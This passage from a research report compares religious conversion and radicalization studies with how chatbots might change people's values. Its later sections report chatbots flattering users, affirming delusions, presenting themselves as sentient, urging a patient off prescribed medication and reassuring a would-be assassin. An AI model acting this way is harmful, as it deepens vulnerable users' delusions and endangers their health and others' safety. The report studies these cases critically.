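The first six conditions were enough for what Lofland and Stark call verbal conversion, in which people sincerely said they believed but did little about it. Total converts, who gave the group their money and spare time, also needed the seventh. Five of the earliest converts spent many months saying they believed, but committed themselves only after the missionary moved in with two of them, a few dozen yards from two of the others. Another woman took 11 months to give up her own flat and join the communal house. Within two months of moving in, she went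 from lukewarm belief to total dedication.

A participant who gives a different rating on an opinion slider after talking with a chatbot is at best like what Lofland and Stark called a verbal convert, someone who had met six conditions for conversion but still hadn't changed how they lived.

### Friends before beliefs

The fifth condition, attachment to members, was the surprising one because it often formed while people still found the doctrine doubtful or even bizarre. Lofland and Stark wrote that "final conversion was coming to accept the opinions of one's friends." The missionary herself had lived in Moon's house and enjoyed his company before she could agree with his message. After one graduate student had turned his life over to her, he told an observer that he was still resolving the problems he had found in her teaching.

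Personal ties could also pull people out. A newly married student was drawn to the group, but its meetings embarrassed his wife. One night he announced in tears that he was leaving, though he still thought the message was probably true. He stopped believing it only months later. His friendships changed before his belief did, whereas in the conspiracy experiments evidence changed the belief, and any change in a person's friendships would have had to come afterwards.

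Later research mostly supports this. Everton, in *Networks and Religion*, reviews work by Stark and Bainbridge showing that people were much more likely to become Mormons if they first made friends with Mormons. A 2014 blog post, also titled *Networks and Religion*, describes instructions that told church members to avoid talking about religion while making these friends and to mention their faith only later.

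Knowing a member may show only how converts came across the group, since people hear about most things from friends, including groups they never join. Comparing people who had already joined avoids this problem. In their study of a group that expected the world to end soon, Stark and Bainbridge found that 14% of the leaders' close relatives quit, compared with 25% of people related only to those relatives and two thirds of members with no family in the group. All of them had heard the same prophecy. But members with family in the group had more to lose by quitting, so some may have stayed without believing.

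Doctrine also matters in conversion. Barker (2018) argues in *The Unification Church* that researchers have often overlooked how many young people the church's religious teaching attracted. A friend may get someone to listen, but the teaching also has to appeal to that person.

### Joining without converting

Other researchers soon tested the seven conditions on other groups. Snow and Phillips, in *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, studied an American Buddhist movement and found that only daily contact with members seemed essential. Greil and Rudy (1984), in *What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion?*, compared ten case studies, including the original one. Close bonds within the group were important in eight of them, and intensive involvement in all ten. Prior seeking and weak or broken ties to outsiders each appeared in six. These two conditions mattered mainly in groups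 that the public looked down on and that required members to give up their old roles. Someone who joins a respectable church can keep her job and her friends, who may encourage her.

The first condition, long-felt strain, has weaker support. Converts usually say they were unhappy before, but by the time they tell the story they have learned to see their old life as lost. In one study that Greil and Rudy cite, Catholics who had joined the Pentecostal movement reported a lot of stress, but so did similar Catholics who hadn't joined. In *The sociology of conversion narratives*, McKinnon asks how a story shaped by a conversion can be used to explain it. Converts' reports of events are safer evidence than their reports of past feelings. A convert who says he met the group a month after moving to San Francisco is probably right about the timing, even if he exaggerates how miserable he was.

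A more serious problem for the question of deep values is that most of the ten studies counted people who joined, without checking whether they had changed inside. But some active members of a UFO cult privately doubted what its leaders taught, and some people committed to the Hare Krishna movement long before they understood its ideas. Greil and Rudy also distinguish conversion, a radical change of outlook and identity, from "alternation", a milder change such as moving from one kind of Christianity to another.

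Even Lofland and Stark's total converts may have kept some of their old terminal values. One had long believed he was destined to renew the church. Another had dreamed of a business empire and had just gone bankrupt. The group promised converts that they would help rule the restored world, with the best places for those who joined early. A man who had always wanted to be important could believe this and keep the same goal, with a new belief about how to reach it. Giving up a job in a plywood factory is also a small sacrifice for someone who believes the factory will be gone by 1967.

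That account probably explains less the longer someone stays. The movement kept recruiting and became famous in the 1970s, even though the restored world didn't arrive in 1967, so members who stayed must have had some reason other than the date. They may have come to want the movement to succeed for its own sake, much as the reluctant runner came to love running, or they may have had nowhere else to go. We can't tell which, because nobody measured their values before they joined.

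### A thousand people in London

By the mid-1970s many parents had the simpler explanation that the church had brainwashed their children. The idea came largely from the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, whose 1961 book described people who had been through "thought reform" in Communist China. The psychologist Margaret Singer and others applied it to new religious movements. In its popular form, it held that people could neither resist recruiters' techniques nor undo their effects. Some parents paid "deprogrammers" to kidnap their adult children and hold them until they gave up their faith. Robbins, in *Constructing cultist mind control*, points out that the accusation also avoided the defence of religious freedom, because people who have been forced into a religion aren't practising it freely.

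The sociologist Eileen Barker checked how well the techniques worked by following more than 1,000 people who had agreed to attend residential workshops in the London area in 1979. In *Stepping out of the Ivory Tower*, Barker (2011) reports that about 90% didn't join, and most of those who did left by their own choice within two years. According to a review of her book in The Spectator (1984), members never left guests alone and showered them with compliments, and 4% of those who attended were full-time members two years later.

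A method that fails with 960 out of 1,000 people is not irresistible. An American study of 104 potential recruits had similar results. Greil and Rudy report that those who joined had a stronger need to belong and fewer outside ties than those who only attended. So who joined depended partly on people's needs and social ties before the workshop, though this doesn't rule out an effect from the workshop itself.

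The brainwashing thesis also relied heavily on former members' testimony. Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, reports that people who had been deprogrammed condemned their old group much more harshly than those who had left on their own. Perhaps deprogramming taught them to see themselves as victims, or perhaps parents were more likely to hire a deprogrammer for those who had the worst time. People who left on their own also had a reason to deny having been controlled, since it is embarrassing to have been fooled.

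Defenders of the thesis reasonably reply that Barker's 4% is remarkably high for a weekend. Only about 1% of the people at Billy Graham's rallies came forward to commit themselves to Christ, and they went home to their families and jobs, while the Unification Church's recruits became full-time missionaries. The comparison isn't quite fair, because people who give up a weekend for a workshop are already more interested than most people in a stadium. Barker compared members with people outside the church, but she didn't randomly assign people to the workshops, so some of the 4% who joined might have joined another movement if they had never met this one. Still, if the weekend redirected the lives of even 20 people in 1,000, it had a powerful influence on them.

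Their second reply is that brainwashing works better for keeping members than for recruiting them. The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki, who began defending the idea in the late 1990s, studied how groups make it hard to leave. Singer's account was also more moderate than the popular version. She wrote in 1979 that cults hold people through their ideology and through pressures that narrow their attention and limit their relationships. Barker's findings are weaker evidence against this claim, because the pressures may not yet have worked on the people who left within two years.

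This milder thesis is close to Lofland and Stark's observation that members live together, see few outsiders and interpret each day's events by the same doctrine. The main remaining dispute is how much choice a person in that position has. Deception makes that choice worse. By one estimate, recruiters misled about half of the church's new American members in the early 1970s before they joined. Someone who goes to a dinner without knowing that a church organized it hasn't agreed to be recruited, but she can still refuse to come back.

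A study that reported only the average change in commitment after these workshops could easily have missed the 40 people whose lives changed most, and the same could happen in a chatbot trial.

### Randomized religion

In all these studies, people chose whether to take part. Two other studies used chance to separate the effect of a religious experience from the traits of the people who seek it.

*Randomizing Religion* (Bryan, Choi and Karlan, 2021) studied 6,276 very poor households in the Philippines, a mostly Catholic country. The researchers worked with a Protestant charity that gave some households 15 weekly half-hour lessons in evangelical Christian values and theology. Some households with these lessons and some without them also had lessons on health and earning a living, so the researchers could isolate the effect of the religious teaching.

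Six months after the lessons ended, households that had received them were more religious. They also earned about 9% more, though they ranked themselves lower economically. They didn't work significantly more or feel significantly more satisfied with their lives. After 30 months, they were no longer detectably more religious than the other households, but they were more likely to call themselves Protestant and less likely to call themselves Catholic.

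The religious identity outlasted the fervour that had presumably led to it. A new affiliation can sustain itself, as Kiley and Vaisey suggested when they found that changes in churchgoing tend to last. It may also mean little, since a woman can call herself a Protestant because she now sits with different neighbours on Sunday and still care about the same things as before. In Greil and Rudy's terms, moving from one church to another is usually alternation. The researchers suspect that the lessons raised incomes by making people more persistent, but this comes from an exploratory analysis. Persistence is also a trait that helps people reach whatever goals they have, not a goal in itself.

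The other study is about the Hajj, the pilgrimage to Mecca. More Pakistanis apply to go than there are places, so the government holds a lottery. In *Estimating the Impact of the Hajj* (2009), Clingingsmith, Khwaja and Kremer compared winners and losers among 1,605 applicants, five to eight months after the winners came home. Everyone in the study had wanted to go, so prior religious seeking can't explain differences between the two groups.

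Pilgrims prayed and fasted more than the applicants who had lost, and were less attached to local customs such as wearing amulets. They believed more strongly in equality and harmony among ethnic groups, Muslim sects and religions, and were more accepting of education and jobs for women. Any pressure they felt to sound devout just after returning from Mecca wouldn't explain why they became more favourable to women's employment.

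This is one of the better signs of a change in values in this report, because it lasted for months and showed up on many issues that weren't the purpose of the trip. But the researchers think the most likely cause is that pilgrims met Muslims from all over the world, and meeting people also changes beliefs. For example, a man who had assumed that Islam forbids women to work may have met devout Malaysian women with careers. He would then have a new belief about what his religion allows but be just as committed to following it. The study had no general values questionnaire that could separate changes in values from changes in beliefs.

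The pilgrimage also combined weeks away from home, shared ritual, contact with strangers and strong emotion. If Paul is right about transformative experience, reading about the Hajj couldn't have replaced going. The researchers found less evidence that the pilgrims' new standing at home had changed them, which counts somewhat against the importance of a new role.

### Robot preachers and advice on changing faith

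There is little direct evidence on AI and religious commitment, and the best-known experiments predate today's chatbots. In *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* (2023), Jackson and colleagues compared visitors to a Buddhist temple in Kyoto who had heard a robot preach with those who had heard a human priest. The robot's listeners found it less credible and donated less. In a Taoist temple in Singapore, the researchers randomly assigned people to hear the same sermon from a robot or a priest, and got similar results. A third experiment suggested that people found AI preachers less credible partly because they doubted that a machine can think and feel.

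Believers often judge a preacher by whether he lives by his message, and a robot that preaches self-denial hasn't given anything up. But these robots recited sermons to temple visitors. They didn't answer questions, remember anyone's troubles or reply in the middle of the night, so the results may not apply to someone who confides in a chatbot.

In two surveys with a total of 695 Americans, *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues) found that more religious people were more open to seeking moral advice from AI. This seems to be mainly because they seek moral advice from more sources in general, including friends and family. The finding doesn't contradict the robot experiments, because a believer may ask a chatbot for advice about forgiving her brother and still not feel inspired to pray.

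Some people also ask chatbots whether to change their religion. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026) tested how 20 models respond. The researchers wrote to each model as a lifelong member of one religion who felt drawn to another, and asked for its thoughts. They covered switches in both directions between every pair of 14 groups, including atheists and agnostics, for a total of 182 questions per model. Another model scored the answers from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging), and its scores on a sample mostly agreed with those of six human raters.

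No model treated all the groups alike. On average, the models were more supportive of joining the Catholic, Bahá'í and Sikh faiths than of leaving them, and more supportive of leaving atheism, agnosticism and the Jehovah's Witnesses than of joining them. Anthropic's models tended to discourage a change of faith in general, while the others tended to encourage it. The answers rarely told the user outright what to do, but xAI's Grok 4.20 gave strongly encouraging or discouraging answers more than 20% of the time for every group.

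Uneven answers aren't necessarily biased, because some religions don't accept converts and some demand much more of members than others. A sensible friend might also give different advice about each. The researchers tested the models with no history of earlier conversations, and didn't measure whether the answers influenced anyone. The people most likely to ask are already seekers and close to a decision, and Lofland and Stark's model suggests that a single answer would rarely matter to anyone else.

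### What a chatbot could supply

Five conditions recur across this research, though not every conversion needs all of them. No study has tested whether a chatbot can supply them, so the two right-hand columns are informed guesses.

| Condition | What a chatbot might do alone | What seems to need other people |
|---|---|---|
| Prior seeking | Meet seekers early, because they come to it with questions | Little, since groups also depend on people who are already looking |
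| Personal bonds | Become a confidant for some users | Friends who would miss a person who left |
| Repeated practice | Suggest a daily prayer or exercise and ask how it went | Shared ritual, and members who notice an absence |
| A new role | Tell users they have a calling | Duties, a title and people who rely on them |
| Separation from old ties | Take up their evenings, or encourage doubts about their friends | A new household or circle to replace the old one |

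It is most uncertain whether AI can reproduce the role of bonds in conversion. Some Claude users do become emotionally attached, but a bond with a member also brought Lofland and Stark's converts into a group of people who held the same view and kept each other from wavering. When one of the early converts began to doubt, the others were there to talk her round. A chatbot can also talk to a doubter at any hour, but it doesn't give up anything for the cause, and if the robot experiments are a guide, that may make it less convincing.

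A new role seems to be the hardest thing for a chatbot to give someone. It can tell Daniel every night that he was born to preach, but he becomes a preacher only when people come to listen. Until then he can drop the idea without letting anyone down.

The Philippine lessons would be easier to teach without a group, since a chatbot could teach half an hour of theology a week. Researchers could give the same 15 lessons to some people through a chatbot and to others through a pastor and a class. If the chatbot's students also became more religious but didn't change churches, that would suggest that teaching is enough to change commitment temporarily, but that people need a group to take on a new identity.

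Outside an experiment, a chatbot doesn't have to bring about a conversion by itself. Someone who has just moved to a new city and lost touch with her old friends might ask it about the meaning of life for a few weeks, and it might suggest that she visit a nearby congregation. The people there could then give her friends, a religious practice and a role in the group. Years later, she might say her conversion began on her first Sunday there and not mention the chatbot.

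## Radicalization and case reports of chatbot users

Radicalization is the process by which people come to support or take part in political violence. It seems a likely place to find changes of deep values, because some people give up as much for a political cause as converts do for a religion, and a few of them kill for it. But most supporters of violence never take part in it, and some participants never much believed in the cause.

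### Radical opinions and radical acts

The psychologists McCauley and Moskalenko (2017), in *Understanding Political Radicalization*, use two pyramids to separate opinions from actions. The opinion pyramid rises from people who don't care about the cause, through people who sympathize with it and people who think it justifies violence, to people who feel personally obliged to use violence. The action pyramid rises from people who do nothing, through legal activists and people who break the law, to terrorists who attack civilians. People can skip levels in either pyramid.

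Far more people are at the top of the opinion pyramid than at the top of the action pyramid. In the polls McCauley and Moskalenko cite, at least 5% of Muslims in the United States and Britain thought that suicide bombing in defence of Islam was sometimes or often justified. That is about 50,000 adults in each country, but only hundreds at most had taken part in jihadist violence. If the figure was 500, 99% of the people with radical opinions had not acted on them. In *QAnon*, Moskalenko and McCauley (2021) make the same point about the conspiracy theory. Millions of Americans shared its beliefs, and some followers joined the Capitol riot of January 2021, but the threat of radical action from believers was relatively small.

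People also act without radical opinions. They may want revenge, status or an escape from their problems, or follow a friend who is already involved. Some adopt the ideology only after joining, like the converts who made friends in the Unification Church before they accepted its teaching. A person can therefore risk his life for a cause whose values he doesn't hold, so costly behaviour is weaker evidence of new values than it seems.

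People who attack alone are harder to explain this way, since no group draws them in. McCauley and Moskalenko suggest that there are two kinds. One is isolated, often depressed and aggrieved, while the other is socially connected and feels unusually strong sympathy for victims. Clayton Waagner, who shut down abortion clinics across the United States with anthrax threats, decided to act while holding his stillborn granddaughter. That experience may have made a principle he already held feel urgent, without giving him a new one.

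### The need to matter

*Making Violent Extremists*, by the psychologist Arie Kruglanski and his colleagues, attributes violent extremism to a need, a narrative and a network. The need is to matter and have meaning in one's life. The narrative is a belief about which cause will make people matter and why that cause justifies violence, and the network is the people who already hold that belief.

A young man who has lost his job and his fiancée might read that his people are under attack and that those who defend them are heroes, meet some men who take this seriously, and come to think of himself as a soldier. His identity has then changed. But if Kruglanski is right, his terminal value hasn't, because he wanted to matter all along, as some of the Unification Church's early converts did.

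McCauley and Moskalenko object that the theory is too general to distinguish from older ones, in which people become angry because they have less status than they think they should. Almost any motive can be redescribed as a wish to matter. Ellenberg (2025), who wrote her dissertation under Kruglanski, adds that narrative and network can't be separated in practice, because a narrative belongs to the group that shares it. Chatbots could test this, since a chatbot can supply a narrative and keep repeating it. It is unclear whether a narrative that a person shares only with a machine influences them as strongly as one shared with a group.

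### Commitments that money hardens

A moral commitment should hold even when giving it up would bring a benefit. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* with 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. All of them opposed certain compromises for peace, such as giving up land or sovereignty over East Jerusalem. Some opposed these compromises no matter how much their people would benefit, and Ginges and colleagues call what this group was defending a sacred value. Among the settlers, 46% believed that giving up part of the Land of Israel was never permissible.

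Each participant responded to one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. The first contained only the compromise. The second added a benefit, such as $1,000 a year for every Palestinian family for ten years. In the third, the other side also gave up something sacred, or acknowledged the participant's sacred claim.

The benefit made the deal more acceptable to people who merely had a strong preference, but it made those with a sacred value angrier and more supportive of violent opposition. Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on them, roughly halving the odds that a student would feel intense anger and disgust and cutting the odds that a settler would strongly support violence by three-quarters. Atran reports on the Library of Social Science website (2018) that material offers can also backfire in this way among Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians.

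In the expectancy-value formula, adding a good consequence to a deal should improve a person's attitude to it. The formula could still hold if the money also adds a bad consequence, the shame of having sold something holy. But one benefit offered to settlers, a life free of war and terrorism, is harder to see as a bribe, and offering it backfired too.

These experiments show how people defend a commitment against an offer. Nobody tried to argue them out of it, so the results don't show whether a patient chatbot could. They do suggest that listing the practical advantages of a compromise, as chatbots readily do, could make some people more hostile. The symbolic concessions worked by respecting the sacred value, much as moral reframing does, so people may have become less angry without becoming less committed.

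### Leaving violence without changing one's mind

The two pyramids also matter for deradicalization programmes, which try to lead extremists away from violence by changing what they believe or only what they do. McCauley (2020) suggests in *The ABC Model* that it may be easier to stop radical action if one gives up on changing radical opinion. He bases this on argument rather than a trial, but it affects how to read any programme's success rate. If few graduates return to violence, they might have stopped without the programme, and they may still think the violence was right. Asking them doesn't settle it, because prisoners who hope for release have a reason to say their views have changed.

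*The Psychology of Radicalization and Deradicalization*, by Kruglanski, Gelfand and colleagues, bases its account of both processes on the need to matter. This implies that a man could leave a violent group because a trade or a family now makes him feel important. His life would have changed a great deal, but he would still be motivated by the need to matter.

### The crossbow at Windsor

On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, 19, walked through the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow and told a police officer that he was there to kill the Queen. He had spent much of that month talking to Sarai, a companion he had created on the chatbot app Replika. He pleaded guilty to three offences and was sentenced to nine years in custody, starting in a secure hospital.

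The judge heard six days of psychiatric evidence, so this case is much better documented than most. He found that Chail had thought of killing the Queen earlier in 2021, before becoming psychotic (Hilliard, 2023, *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard*). Chail said he mainly wanted to avenge the 1919 massacre of Indian civilians in Amritsar. He bought the crossbow on 9 November and joined Replika on 2 December, so the chatbot can't have given him the idea.

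The chatbot did encourage Chail. When he asked whether he was mad or delusional, it said it didn't think so. It reassured him when he wondered about acting sooner, and agreed that they would be united in death. Chail later told a psychiatrist that joining Sarai in the afterlife had been quite a big motive. But the chatbot had also told him that his purpose was to live, and Hilliard accepted that Chail abandoned his plan when he remembered this.

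Two of the psychiatrists thought Chail had been psychotic. The third thought he was a lonely young man who wanted purpose and notoriety and still knew he was talking to a machine. This psychiatrist also thought the chatbot may have strengthened his intentions. Hilliard concluded that Chail was psychotic by Christmas. In McCauley and Moskalenko's terms, Chail was at the top of the opinion pyramid before he opened the app. The chatbot may have helped him move up the action pyramid, and one of its remarks may then have helped him stop.

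### Three patients

The clinical reports also describe people who brought a wish or a worry to the chatbot. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old patient, a medical professional with depression, anxiety and ADHD who had never been psychotic. After 36 hours without sleep, she began asking ChatGPT whether her dead brother, a software engineer, had left behind an AI version of himself. It warned her that it could never replace him. But during another sleepless night, it told her that she wasn't crazy and was "at the edge of something". Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, convinced that she could talk to her brother.

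She recovered within a week on medication. Three months later, off the medication and short of sleep again, she had the same delusion, this time largely without the chatbot's encouragement. Pierre and colleagues say this suggests the chatbot's role could have been coincidental, but they also conclude from the first set of chat logs that it helped the delusion form. A psychiatrist who wasn't involved told Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* that the chatbot was unlikely to be the only cause. Her wish to speak to her brother did not come from the chatbot.

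*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who had taken psilocybin, ketamine and cocaine and then slept about five hours in six nights. ChatGPT told him, "you've completed Level 1 of Enlightenment", and discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic that doctors had prescribed. It also advised him to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan. Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause of his psychosis.

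The man recovered over the following weeks. He writes that he has since spent a lot of time studying consciousness. This could be a lasting change in what he cares about, but the drugs or the psychosis could have caused it as easily as the chatbot.

*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a third patient, a 19-year-old already in treatment for psychosis. He called his chatbot Noah and described it as the only person who understood him. It agreed with him that all chemicals are poisons and encouraged him to skip his medication. His delusions weakened over about three months, as he received long-acting injections, spent more time with other people and used the chatbot less. He ended up disappointed that Noah had misled him. Any of the three changes might have helped, and a single case can't show which did.

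Like Daniel's loss of faith, a delusion can pass most of the five tests and still be only a change of belief. Correcting the facts doesn't show that only a belief has changed, because a delusion persists whatever the evidence against it.

### Agreement, escalation and isolation

Many of the reported cases start with ordinary chatbot use. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* describes a common course in which the user moves from practical tasks to personal questions, then enters a cycle in which the chatbot agrees and the user's conviction grows, and finally loses touch with what other people consider real. Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Toronto, had used ChatGPT for questions about his dog and his weight. In May 2025 he asked it about pi, and it was soon telling him that he was creating a new framework for understanding the world (Michigan Public, 2026).

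Repeated agreement from a chatbot can make a person much more confident, even if each instance adds little. Suppose a man thinks there is a 1% chance that he has made a great discovery, or odds of 1 to 99. He assumes that the chatbot is twice as likely to praise the idea if it is good as if it is bad, so each round of praise doubles the odds. After ten rounds they are 1,024 to 99, or about 91%. But if the chatbot praises everything, its praise is not evidence, and he should still be at 1%. A friend would probably have told him this by the third round, so it matters whether he is still talking to friends. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses a formal model to argue that flattery can mislead even a person who weighs evidence perfectly.

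The most detailed study of real conversations is *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026). They analysed 391,562 messages from 19 users who had reported harm, using another AI model to label the messages. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of flattery or excessive agreement, and in 21% the chatbot presented itself as sentient. Conversations tended to go on much longer after either side expressed affection. Affection may keep people talking, or people who are already attached may both talk longer and express affection.

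Moore and colleagues kept only logs that showed delusions and had no comparison group, so their study can't show whether chatbot flattery causes delusions. Chatbots may flatter ordinary users nearly as much, and most of those users don't develop delusions.

### A church, a movement and seven lawsuits

One of the 19 users did write at length as a prophet who would unite figures from several religions, and tried to found a church. In 2025, users whose chatbots talked about spirals and awakening began to form online communities, a movement now called Spiralism. According to The Week's *Spiralism is the new cult AI users are falling into*, a user and a chatbot write texts that make other chatbots take on the same personality, and the user posts them to draw in more people. The organization CivAI tracked such personalities and found that about 30% went on to organize a project, such as a community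 or a manifesto, according to TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?*.

These communities are the closest thing so far to a chatbot and a group working together. The existence of the communities and their texts is well documented, but nobody has measured how many members have reorganized their lives around them and how many are playing along. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) describes them as showing a milder shift, short of illness, in which people find implausible claims easier to entertain and give the AI or the community new authority. That would be a change in whom people trust, which might later change their values.

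The lawsuits make stronger claims, but their evidence is less settled. In November 2025, two legal organizations filed seven suits against OpenAI, whose allegations included dependency, delusions and suicide. The next month, 42 state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers demanding safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs". A complaint gives one side's account, and its lawyers choose which messages to quote. In Chail's case, the full record showed that the chatbot both encouraged him and told him to live, so a few selected lines could have supported either story.

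Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues describe a reported case that, if accurate, comes closer to a change of commitment. A 29-year-old mother of two with no psychiatric history asked ChatGPT for marriage advice, and later asked whether it could reach other planes of reality. It told her that "guardians" were responding, and she came to believe that one of them was her true partner. She lost her attachment to her husband, though this may have begun before she used ChatGPT, since she first came to it for advice about the marriage.

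### How common the cases are

OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of its weekly users, or 560,000 people according to Shah and Morrin, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. This figure doesn't measure harm caused by ChatGPT, because many of these people would have been ill without it.

Hospital records give a lower bound on the number of cases, because they miss anyone who never saw a psychiatrist or whose psychiatrist didn't record the chatbot use. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) searched the notes of 215,712 patients at an American medical centre and found 28, or 0.013%, whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use. A Danish team found 38 patients with apparent harm among nearly 54,000 (Aarhus University, *New research*). For 11 of them, about 0.02% of all the patients, the harm was worse delusions (PsyPost,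 *AI and mental health*).

Bergson and colleagues judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 cases and set off symptoms in a previously healthy person in 3. They found no case in which patient and chatbot had developed the story together, whereas Moore and colleagues, who read the conversations, say this happened often. Doctors' notes may be too brief to reveal it, but the findings may also differ because Moore and colleagues studied some of the most extreme cases known. For 17 of the 28 patients this was a first psychotic episode, so having no history of psychosis doesn't guarantee safety, although most of the 28 had been in psychiatric treatment before.

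The largest collection of personal accounts comes from a support group. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analysed 185 reports, about half of them from relatives and friends. They judged that 102 described delusions, mostly grandiose, and that the chatbot had endorsed the person's beliefs in 50 of those. More than half of all the reports mentioned isolation, and a third a broken relationship. Only 32% mentioned earlier mental illness, but this is probably an underestimate because the form for people writing about someone else didn't ask about it. The figure was 9% in those reports and 55% in reports people wrote about themselves.

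None of the reports has been verified, and everyone who sent one believed a chatbot had done harm. The form would miss anyone who was happy with how a chatbot had changed them, as would a search for regret in chat logs.
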